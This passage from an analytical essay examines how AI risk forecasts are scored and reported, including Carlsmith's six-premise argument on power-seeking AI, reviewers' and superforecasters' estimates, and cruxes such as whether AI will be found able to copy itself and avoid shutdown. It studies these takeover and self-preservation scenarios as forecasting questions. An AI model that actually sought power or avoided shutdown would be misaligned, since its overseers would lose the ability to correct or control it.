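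Their reasons were quite different, though. Mayland had read the prize rules and concluded that the two-year wait made 2027 almost impossible. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Todd thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new mathematical ideas, and now calls the 7% "woefully off". If the answer for 2027 turns out to be "no", Todd will get an excellent score despite admitting that the forecast rested on a mistaken view of AI. Only the written reasons can distinguish Todd's luck from Mayland's careful reading of the rules.

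Mayland's reasons also show whose judgment he relied on. His 40% for 2030 was about twice the median for both experts and superforecasters. The biggest influence on it was a remark at the beginning of 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. A rival company produced the solution about 20 months after the remark. If LEAP published everyone's reasons under codes, outsiders could count how many other forecasts depended on what Hassabis said.

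### Accuracy records for AI forecasts

Larger records exist, but they mostly score groups. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported on the first 38 of 172 questions from its 2022 tournament to have known answers. The 169 participants had underestimated AI progress:

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
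|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

For the Olympiad, treated as a yes-or-no event, these probabilities give Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. The experts considered the result almost four times as likely as the other group did, but the scores are close because both groups gave it a very low probability.

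The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Readers would need both the overall scores and the scores on the AI questions to see that the experts were better on AI but not in general.

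The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts by about one standard deviation. This is good evidence for using group figures on near-term questions. But individuals did no better than formulas that predicted no change or extended the current trend, and the median didn't beat the trend formula either. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which simple formulas predict well.

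Todd's October 2026 comparison also covers the leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. Someone who read their predictions of six months as six to 18 months would have done fairly well. Todd scores the leaders only as a group, so a reader can't tell which of them were most accurate.

The only individual LEAP forecasts that Todd scores in detail are Todd's own. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Todd traces such misses to two mistakes. The first was forecasting a rate of progress between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one, when the faster trend continued. The second was treating a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as a small step, when it can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd corrected both by the end of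 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since then. A group median can be just as wrong without anyone finding the mistakes that caused the error.

Forecasters underestimated some results but not all. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts with results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The only large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

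*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. In July, with more data, they raised this to about 75%. The grade depends on how the results are combined, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% from the start. Lifland and Kokotajlo were also grading their own predictions, but these were specific and public, so anyone who disagrees with the grade can redo it.

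None of these records shows which forecasters to believe about catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk, and every correlation was close to zero and statistically insignificant. It scored each participant but published the risk estimates grouped by accuracy quartile, so readers can't match an individual's accuracy to their risk estimate. The comparison used only 38 questions, many of them not about AI, so it may have been too weak to detect a modest relationship.

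### Six premises and their reviewers

If the final estimate can't be scored in time, its parts may still be open to inspection. Joe Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, broke the risk into six premises in a 2021 report on AI that seeks power. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith's argument runs as follows:

1. Timelines: by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful, make plans and understand their situation well (65%).
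2. Incentives: people will have strong reasons to build them (80%).
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build systems that pursue the intended goals than to build systems that don't but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. High-impact failures: some of those misaligned systems will seek power over people and do enormous damage (65%).
5. Disempowerment: the problem will grow until humanity has lost essentially all its power (40%).
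6. Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%. Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the argument and published 12 reviews with probabilities, ten of them signed and two anonymous. An academic economist also reviewed the report but declined to make the review public.

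The 12 overall estimates run from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Their median is about 2.8% and their mean is about 17%. Either would be a poor guide to what the reviewers thought, because even reviewers with the same overall estimate could disagree about nearly everything. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team both arrived at 2%:

| Premise | Wallace | Anonymous engineer |
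|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 10% | 90% |
| Incentives | 80% | 50% |
| Alignment difficulty | 30% | 80% |
| High-impact failures | 95% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 75% | 90% |
| Catastrophe | No answer | 70% |
| **Overall** | **2%** | **2%** |

Wallace doubted such AI would arrive by 2070 but thought misaligned systems, if people built them, would almost certainly do great damage. The engineer expected the technology to arrive and to be hard to align, but thought early warnings and corrections would prevent the worst failures. If everyone came to agree that AI of this kind was possible and affordable, Wallace's probabilities would imply a risk of about 17%, and the engineer's about 2.5%.

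When two people disagree about the total, dividing their answers premise by premise shows where the gap comes from. The ratio of two products is the product of the ratios:

P_A / P_B = (a₁/b₁) × (a₂/b₂) × … × (a₆/b₆)

Carlsmith's 5% is about 230,000 times the estimate of David Thorstad, another philosopher. They nearly agreed about timelines, which Carlsmith put at 65% and Thorstad at 75%. Most of the gap comes from two other premises. Carlsmith gave alignment difficulty 40% and Thorstad 0.1%, a factor of 400, and they gave disempowerment 40% and 0.5%, a factor of 80. The remaining four premises, including timelines, together contribute a factor of about seven. Thorstad wanted a better argument that AI systems with many different goals would all tend to seek power, and he doubted that humanity would lose its power permanently. The two should discuss those questions, because more evidence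 that AI is advancing quickly would do almost nothing to bring their estimates closer.

The breakdown can also expose errors. The other anonymous reviewer, an academic computer scientist, gave the final premise a probability far below 0.1%, while every other reviewer who answered it gave at least 50%. The published summary of the reviews suggests that this reviewer may have misread the premise.

### What the superforecasters disputed

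Good Judgment later put the same premises to superforecasters. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, compared their medians with the original estimates:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median | Range among named reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 10% to 85% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% to 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 0.1% to 75% |
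| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 30% to 95% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.5% to 95% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 50% to 98% |
| **Overall** | **5%** | **1%** | **0.00002% to more than 77%** |

(The ranges for the middle premises leave out Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and answered them in a different form.)

Superforecasters considered each of the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did, including the one about the difficulty of alignment, so their lower overall estimate (1% against Carlsmith's 5%) doesn't mean they were less impressed by AI. Multiplying their medians gives the first three premises together a probability of 42%, against Carlsmith's 21%. Their lower estimate comes from the last three premises, for which Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to 25% and theirs to 0.5%.

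The final premise, that it would be an existential catastrophe for AI to take all power from humanity, depends partly on what the AI would do with that power and, unlike the other premises, partly on ethics. Carlsmith gives this as a reason not to defer to the superforecasters' 40%. Their record of predicting elections and wars is little evidence of their moral judgment. A group figure for the whole argument combines this answer with the factual ones, but with a separate estimate for each premise, a reader can accept the superforecasters' first five numbers and replace the sixth.

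Multiplying their six medians gives about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave directly. Part of the gap may come from multiplying medians, but it may also reflect a known weakness of long arguments, which critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. People tend to avoid extreme probabilities, and when judging one premise, they may forget to assume that the earlier ones are true. Someone who cautiously gives each of six premises 80%, when 95% would be right, gets a product of 26% instead of 74%.

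Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, shared this worry as a reviewer. Kokotajlo gave probabilities for the six premises that multiply to 44%, but gave an overall estimate of 65%. Soares objected that the argument should instead list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the grading of *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, thought that asking how to avoid catastrophe, rather than how to reach a safe state, pushed estimates down. These are good reasons to ask forecasters for an overall probability as well as one for each premise. When the two differ, asking the forecaster to explain why often turns up something that wasn't clear from either number.

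Each superforecaster's answers appeared under a label, and Carlsmith found that one person had given two sets of forecasts because the term "strategic awareness" could mean two things. Counting both sets had distorted the median, so Carlsmith averaged the two.

### The search for a question that would settle it

A breakdown shows where people disagree, but they may still be unable to find evidence that would change their minds. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, for an adversarial collaboration published in 2024. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They read, argued, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would most change their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100.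 The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

The worried participants' median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from the discussion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to growing attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

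Suppose a worried participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. The participant's estimate will fall to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their chances, is still 25%. The event is a good crux for this person because learning whether it happens would change the estimate substantially. A good crux for the whole debate also has to bring the two sides closer together on average.

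One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether METR, or a similar group, would discover by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A positive finding would make the skeptics more worried, and a negative one would reassure the other side. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress, which dominate public debate, were not strong cruxes.

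The two sides could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of their disagreement. They also agreed that very capable AI was likely. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But when the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2450 among skeptics and 2045 among worried participants. The two groups gave similar chances of a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, 30% for skeptics and 40% for worried participants.

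This fits the superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's premises. In both projects, the skeptics accepted that powerful AI was likely but doubted the later steps. The adversarial collaboration traced much of the remaining disagreement to how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected broader habits of thought. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

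Better cruxes may exist, and the institute invited readers to propose them. But its results suggest that scoring near-term forecasts may not narrow the disagreement much. Even if one side turns out to have predicted AI much better than the other in 2030, when most of the answers are known, most of the gap between their estimates of catastrophic risk could remain.

### What each member can answer for

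We can't wait for a catastrophe to test a forecast, and we would learn very little from seeing none by 2030. If the worried participants' 20% risk were spread evenly from 2023 to 2100, about 2% would fall by 2030. They would therefore give a 98% chance of no catastrophe by then, and the skeptics would give nearly 100%. Someone who trusted both sides equally in 2023 and saw no catastrophe by 2030 should then put about 49.5% on the worried side and 50.5% on the skeptics.

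A composite claim like Carlsmith's may also be too broad for any one panel member to check in full. A computer scientist who gives 5% overall is partly repeating what other people believe about governments and human values. If the estimate looks wrong ten years later, holding the computer scientist responsible for all of it would be neither fair nor useful, because the mistake may have come from somebody else.

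A record of premises would let a panel hold members accountable for the premises they know about. For each premise, a member could give a probability, say whether it comes from their own research or from trust in someone else, and name an observation that would change it. Members should be free to leave premises blank, because a blank is more informative than a guess that is averaged with other members' guesses. Wallace left the final premise blank, and the anonymous computer scientist did the same for alignment difficulty.

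Some of the premises would eventually produce scores. Once reviewers agree that AI systems of the kind Carlsmith describes are possible and affordable, Wallace's 10% on timelines will score 0.81 and Kokotajlo's 77% will score 0.05. Because the reviews are signed, readers can already use the grading of *AI 2027* as evidence about Kokotajlo's views on the pace of progress. They should not treat it as evidence about Kokotajlo's 95% on disempowerment, which rests on different reasoning.

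Later premises are harder to score because each depends on the ones before it. The fourth has a fairly clear test, since Carlsmith set the threshold for high-impact failures at a trillion dollars of damage. But a member's probability for it is conditional on people having built powerful AI, had strong reasons to do so, and found alignment difficult. If any of those conditions fails, nobody can score the forecast. Nobody may ever be able to score the final premise, because it is partly ethical, though a member can still defend or revise the reasoning.

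Members can also be wrong for reasons that a score won't show. A security expert might judge correctly that a safeguard was weak but overlook that hardly anyone would use it. The expert's written reason would show which judgment to correct. The expert could reasonably answer for the judgment about the safeguard's strength, and the member who studied its adoption could answer for the rest. For this to work, the panel has to fix the wording and date of each entry in advance, because people easily remember their old reasons as better than they were.

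Recording whose judgment each forecaster relied on also shows which estimates share a source. Suppose that eight members of a panel of ten put the probability that alignment is difficult at about 40%, and six of them write that they relied on the same researcher. Readers can then see that the eight estimates reflect at most three independent judgments. If the researcher later finds a mistake, the panel knows which six estimates to revisit.

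## How readers and decision-makers use one number or many

A minister with ten minutes for a briefing on AI wants to know how big the risk is, whether it is growing, and whether it is big enough to act on. A single number helps with all of this more quickly than a table of a panel's coded estimates, and the minister won't check which of those estimates came from the same researcher.

### The case for one number

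People can remember "10% by 2100", repeat it accurately to a colleague and compare it with last year's number. Hardly anyone could do that with 300 separate forecasts. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, argues that debates about AI policy already rely on forecasts, because everyone at a congressional hearing on AI risk assumes that the risk is large enough to matter. But speakers rarely mention the probability they start from. If they had a published "reference set of probabilities", he argues, a critic could at least say that the experts are far too worried and explain what they missed. Karger's model is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has asked about inflation and growth regularly since the 1960s. If a similar figure for AI doubled in two years,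 officials would know that expert opinion had shifted, even without knowing who was on the panel.

However, Karger's reference set has more than one number. In the institute's 2022 tournament, experts gave a 20% chance that at least a tenth of humanity would die within a short period by 2100, and superforecasters gave 9%. Karger wanted readers to see both, and accepts that both may be wrong. His argument therefore supports reporting one figure for each clearly defined group better than it supports reporting a single figure for everybody.

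A group figure can also correct experts' mistakes about each other's views. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey that asked AI researchers for the probability that an AI system with subjective experience will exist by 2034. Their median answer was 25%, but when 269 of them guessed what that median would be, the average guess was 44%. When the survey asked for the year in which the probability would reach 50%, the median answer and the median guess were both 2050. Without a published figure, researchers can't tell when they have misjudged their colleagues' views.

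A group figure also makes it harder for readers to pick the expert they like. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, a report on an American opinion survey, cites publicly stated estimates of the risk ranging from 2% by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to more than 90% by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Even readers who try to be fair may go wrong. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012) found that people who combine several judgments give extra weight to those who express certainty. This habit is likely to mislead them, because confidence is a poor guide to accuracy on many of Cooke's panels. A pooling rule that the panel chose in advance does not give experts extra weight for sounding certain.

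One number is sometimes all that a decision requires. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would prevent a catastrophe that costs $100 billion. An expert who puts the probability of the catastrophe at p should value the safeguard, in billions of dollars, at 100p − 10. Averaging over the whole panel gives

average of (100pᵢ − 10) = 100 × mean − 10

An official who trusts every member equally and has to decide today therefore needs only the mean. If it is 12%, the safeguard is worth $2 billion more than it costs, however much the members disagree. This is a good reason to publish a mean, but it doesn't apply to the median, which most AI panels publish.

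### How a median becomes a fact

Journalists and officials often leave out the details needed to interpret a group figure. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* correctly reported that half of respondents gave 5% or more, so readers could work out that many gave less. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the same result as the view of researchers as a group.

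Neither a single panel number nor a spread of individual answers includes the objections of researchers who declined to take the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 people invited. He told Scientific American that he declined after reading the questions, some of which asked respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task.

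Even an accurate number can mean different things to different people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people inside an AI lab can use a 10% risk of doom as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while people outside take it as a safety warning, since almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a nuclear reactor. The outsiders' reading seems closer to the truth. Someone who says 10% because they know very little is still giving one chance in ten, and should give a different number or none if they don't mean that.

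Karger concedes that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from a group of strangers, and easier to rely on analysts who explain the mechanisms behind a decision. A group figure may therefore influence decisions less than its advantages suggest, unless it comes with a short explanation.

### When experts contradict each other

Readers of individual estimates see experts contradict each other, and many people dislike that more than they dislike vagueness. Two forecasters might agree that the chance of rain is between 30% and 50%, or one might say 30% and the other 50%. The uncertainty is about the same in both cases. In three studies of choices like this, Smithson (1999, *Conflict aversion*) found that people generally preferred the forecasters who agreed on a vague answer. People also considered sources less credible when they contradicted each other.

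People's preference between vague and conflicting estimates depended on what was at stake. When the outcome was bad, they split almost evenly, and when a bad outcome was very likely, they preferred conflicting estimates, perhaps because one of the two sources offered some hope. But conflicting sources lost credibility whether the outcome was good or bad. A panel that publishes sharply different estimates of AI catastrophe might therefore lose some trust, even among readers who want to see the differences.

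Professionals react too, though less consistently. Cabantous (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, asked 78 French actuaries to price insurance. They charged more when loss forecasts conflicted than when they were imprecise. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, tested the same idea with 80 American insurance professionals, who priced cover for homes facing $100,000 in damage from a flood, a hurricane or a fire. The participants used advice from two risk-modeling firms. Either both firms put the annual probability at 1%, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, or they disagreed, one estimating 0.5% and the other 2%.

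Average one-year premiums were 25% higher when the firms gave the same range than when they agreed on 1%, and 30% higher when they disagreed. The difference between these two increases was not statistically significant. For fires, premiums were 8% lower when the firms disagreed than when they gave the same range.

The insurers' opinions of the firms are more relevant to AI. For fires, 58% of insurers agreed that both firms had done their work very well when the firms gave the same precise answer, but only 20% did when the firms disagreed. For floods and hurricanes, the differences weren't statistically significant. Cabantous and colleagues note that insurers have plenty of data on house fires but much less on catastrophes. People may treat disagreement as a sign of incompetence mainly where they expect experts to know the answer. If so, a panel on AI catastrophe could protect its reputation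 by explaining at the start why nobody has good data.

Showing readers exactly where experts disagree may also make the disagreement less off-putting. In *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019) asked 470 North American adults to imagine running an art gallery and hiring experts to spot forgeries. In some pairs, both experts were unsure, judging for example that between 8 and 12 of 20 works were genuine. In others, one expert said 8 and the other said 12. When participants saw only these totals, they chose the unsure pair over the conflicting pair 65% of the time. When they saw a table of each expert's verdict on every work, this fell to 57%. In both formats, they chose experts who agreed on a precise answer over either alternative more than 80% of the time. The choices were hypothetical, with no money at stake, but the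 results suggest that a table showing experts' judgments on each premise of an AI risk estimate would put readers off less than two conflicting totals.

The dislike of conflict may also depend on having an alternative to compare it with. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, participants overwhelmingly avoided a conflicting gamble when they had to choose between it and an equivalent vague one. When they chose between each gamble and a smaller but certain payment, they treated the two gambles alike. Most readers of a panel's report see only the published version, so open disagreement could count against the panel less than the side-by-side studies suggest.

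### Ranges and trust

A panel can avoid printing a clash of opinions by putting a range beside its group figure. Organizations often fear that admitting uncertainty will cost them trust. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one, 1,122 participants read about the number of unemployed people in Britain, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. The unemployment text gave an estimate of 1,484,000, either alone, with a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or with a sentence saying it could be somewhat higher or lower. Average ratings across the three topics were:

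| What participants read | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The number and a range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The number and a verbal warning | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Participants noticed the range and trusted the writers just as much. Their trust in the number fell slightly, but the drop was statistically significant only when the researchers combined all four experiments. The verbal warning reduced trust much more. This is a good reason to publish "between 1% and 20%" instead of "experts differ".

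van der Bles and colleagues also worked with *BBC News*, whose website showed readers different versions of a real article on unemployment. Among the 1,531 who answered questions afterward, those who saw the rate as "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered it a little more uncertain, but trusted the figure and the statisticians no less. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same for COVID-19 statistics in a survey of 10,519 people.

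The averages combine some opposite reactions to ranges. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, reports that, depending on the study, 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

These results probably carry over to a panel whose members mostly agree, but less certainly to estimates of AI catastrophe. The top of the unemployment range is 10% higher than the bottom, while the top of a range from 0.1% to 60% is 600 times the bottom. The experiments also concerned facts about the present that statisticians had measured imperfectly, not forecasts on which experts disagree.

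Readers may not take in how wide a range is. In another of the experiments, halving or doubling the unemployment range made no statistically significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. They saw that there was a range but had no way to judge whether it was wide.

### Messages about consensus

Some communicators want a single figure because they hope that agreement among experts will persuade people to act. Climate researchers have tested this many times. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports an experiment in which some of the 10,527 participants read that climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message changed what people thought scientists believed by about half a standard deviation, their own beliefs by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, and their worry by even less. It had no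 direct effect on support for public action. Adding that scientists also agree that climate change is a crisis made no further difference.

People also revise their estimates of expert agreement when a message reports less of it. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, participants' average estimate of the share of scientists who agree on climate change started at 79%. It rose to 92% after a message reporting high consensus and fell to 67% after one reporting lower consensus. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* found that a consensus message about vaccination raised people's estimates of expert agreement by about 10 percentage points, but found no causal evidence that this increased support for vaccination.

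Two recent projects tested how messages about AI affect readers, but neither compared a panel's group figure with its members' separate estimates. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which consensus messages led people to perceive more agreement among scientists. That perception was associated with more favorable beliefs about AI and more hope, which were in turn associated with more support for AI research. The evidence for this indirect effect on support is weaker because the researchers randomly assigned the messages but not the beliefs or the hope. An experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, which the University of Zurich described in 2025, found that people who read warnings of an AI apocalypse stayed just as alert to AI's present harms.

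Results from climate research may not apply well to AI. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) reports that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they think AI research is causing unintended consequences. But political ideology predicts opinions of AI science much less well, so a consensus message might meet less partisan resistance.

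AI experts also have no consensus on catastrophe like the one on the causes of climate change. "97% of scientists agree" gives the share of scientists who accept a claim. A median estimate of 10% doesn't show how many experts agree, and half the panel could have given probabilities near zero. Presenting a median as a consensus would mask disagreement, as Beatty found joint statements can, and the climate results suggest it wouldn't gain much public support for action.

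### A mean on one side of a threshold

Policymakers often compare a risk estimate with a limit. Saeri and colleagues write in their 2026 Delphi study that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", which would probably trigger mandatory safeguards. In a footnote, they call 10% a "descriptive reference level", not an objective threshold, and warn that small changes to their severity scale could move individual risks across it.

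While designing the study, the researchers raised the scale's threshold for catastrophic financial losses from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some AI risks already seem to cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The level below catastrophic still stopped at $10 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had to choose between two levels that both excluded it.

Some of the results are close enough to 10% for such details to matter. False information had a mean of 12.8%, with a confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%. If companies and governments take cost-effective measures, five risks have means of 11% or 12%, while AI misalignment has 9%. A regulator who acted on those five and ignored misalignment would be relying on a gap of two or three percentage points. The broader conclusion is more robust, since all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more even with those measures, and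 a regulator who considers 10% intolerable would probably not accept 9% either.

Readers also can't calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe from the separate estimates alone, because it depends on how the risks are related. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they could only happen together, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that at least one catastrophe is very likely, because they never asked about the joint probability and the risks are probably correlated. Publishing every expert's answers would not provide that joint probability.

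A mean just above the threshold can come from very different panels. Here are two imaginary ones with 100 members each:

| | United panel | Divided panel |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 50 members say 11%, 50 say 13% | 90 members say 4%, 10 say 84% |
| Mean | 12% | 12% |
| Median | 12% | 4% |
| Members above 10% | 100 | 10 |

By the earlier arithmetic, both means justify spending $10 billion on the safeguard if the regulator has to decide immediately and trusts every member equally. But a regulator with time to investigate should treat the two panels differently.

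The united panel's members, whether at 11% or 13%, all favor the safeguard, so finding out which of them are right wouldn't change the decision. Finding out who is right on the divided panel could change it. If the ten alarmed members are right, the safeguard is worth $84 billion and costs $10 billion, a gain of $74 billion. If the other 90 are right, it is worth only $4 billion, and the regulator shouldn't buy it. With a one-in-ten chance that the alarmed members are right, investigating first has an expected gain of 0.1 × $74 billion, or $7.4 billion, compared with $2 billion from buying the safeguard immediately. A quick and conclusive investigation would therefore be worth up to $5.4 billion.

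This calculation treats the share of experts who hold a view as the chance that the view is right, an assumption Keith rejects. The regulator may do better by asking who the ten are. If they are the panel's only security specialists and have all tested companies' current safeguards, the risk could be much higher than 12%. If they are colleagues who share one unpublished argument, it could be much lower. Because investigations can be slow, the regulator might require cheaper measures, such as incident reports, in the meantime.

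The Delphi panel probably resembles the divided panel more than the united one, because its members disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

### Reporting in layers

A panel can give ministers a number to use and still let critics check the answers behind it. It can print a group figure as the headline, put the spread beside it, and list each member's answers and reasons under a code in an appendix. Saeri and colleagues do something similar, with means in the main text, full confidence intervals and experts' reasons in supplementary files, and the data online.

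The evidence on whether people read the detail beneath a summary is mostly anecdotal. Few senators reportedly read past the summary of the intelligence estimate on Iraq, though they had a stronger reason to read on than most readers do. But a few determined readers can be enough to correct the record. The critics who found LEAP's error, Good Judgment in its dispute over ForecastBench, and those who reanalyzed Cooke's panels all relied on details that most people skip. These readers were all specialists or had a stake in the result. An appendix helps people like them, but it won't inform a minister who reads only the summary.

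Anything that could reverse a decision therefore belongs in the headline or right next to it. The evidence that people read this layer is better, since the *BBC News* readers noticed a range mid-sentence. But "12% (range 4% to 84%)" would describe the divided panel badly, because readers might imagine answers spread evenly between the two. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* recommends showing the distribution of answers, not just a summary figure. For the divided panel, one sentence is enough: "The mean is 12%, but 90 of the 100 members gave 4% and the other ten gave 84%." Another sentence could give the main reason for the split, which would partly address Karger's worry about black boxes.

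LEAP could test whether this works, because it already surveys members of the public. It could show a third of them the mean alone, a third the mean and a sentence about the spread, and a third the mean, the sentence and a link to the coded answers. It could then ask how many experts they think were above 10%, how much they trust the panel and what they would want a regulator to do. It could also count how many people opened the link. The same test on a few dozen officials would be harder to arrange but more informative, since they are the ones who will compare the number with a threshold.
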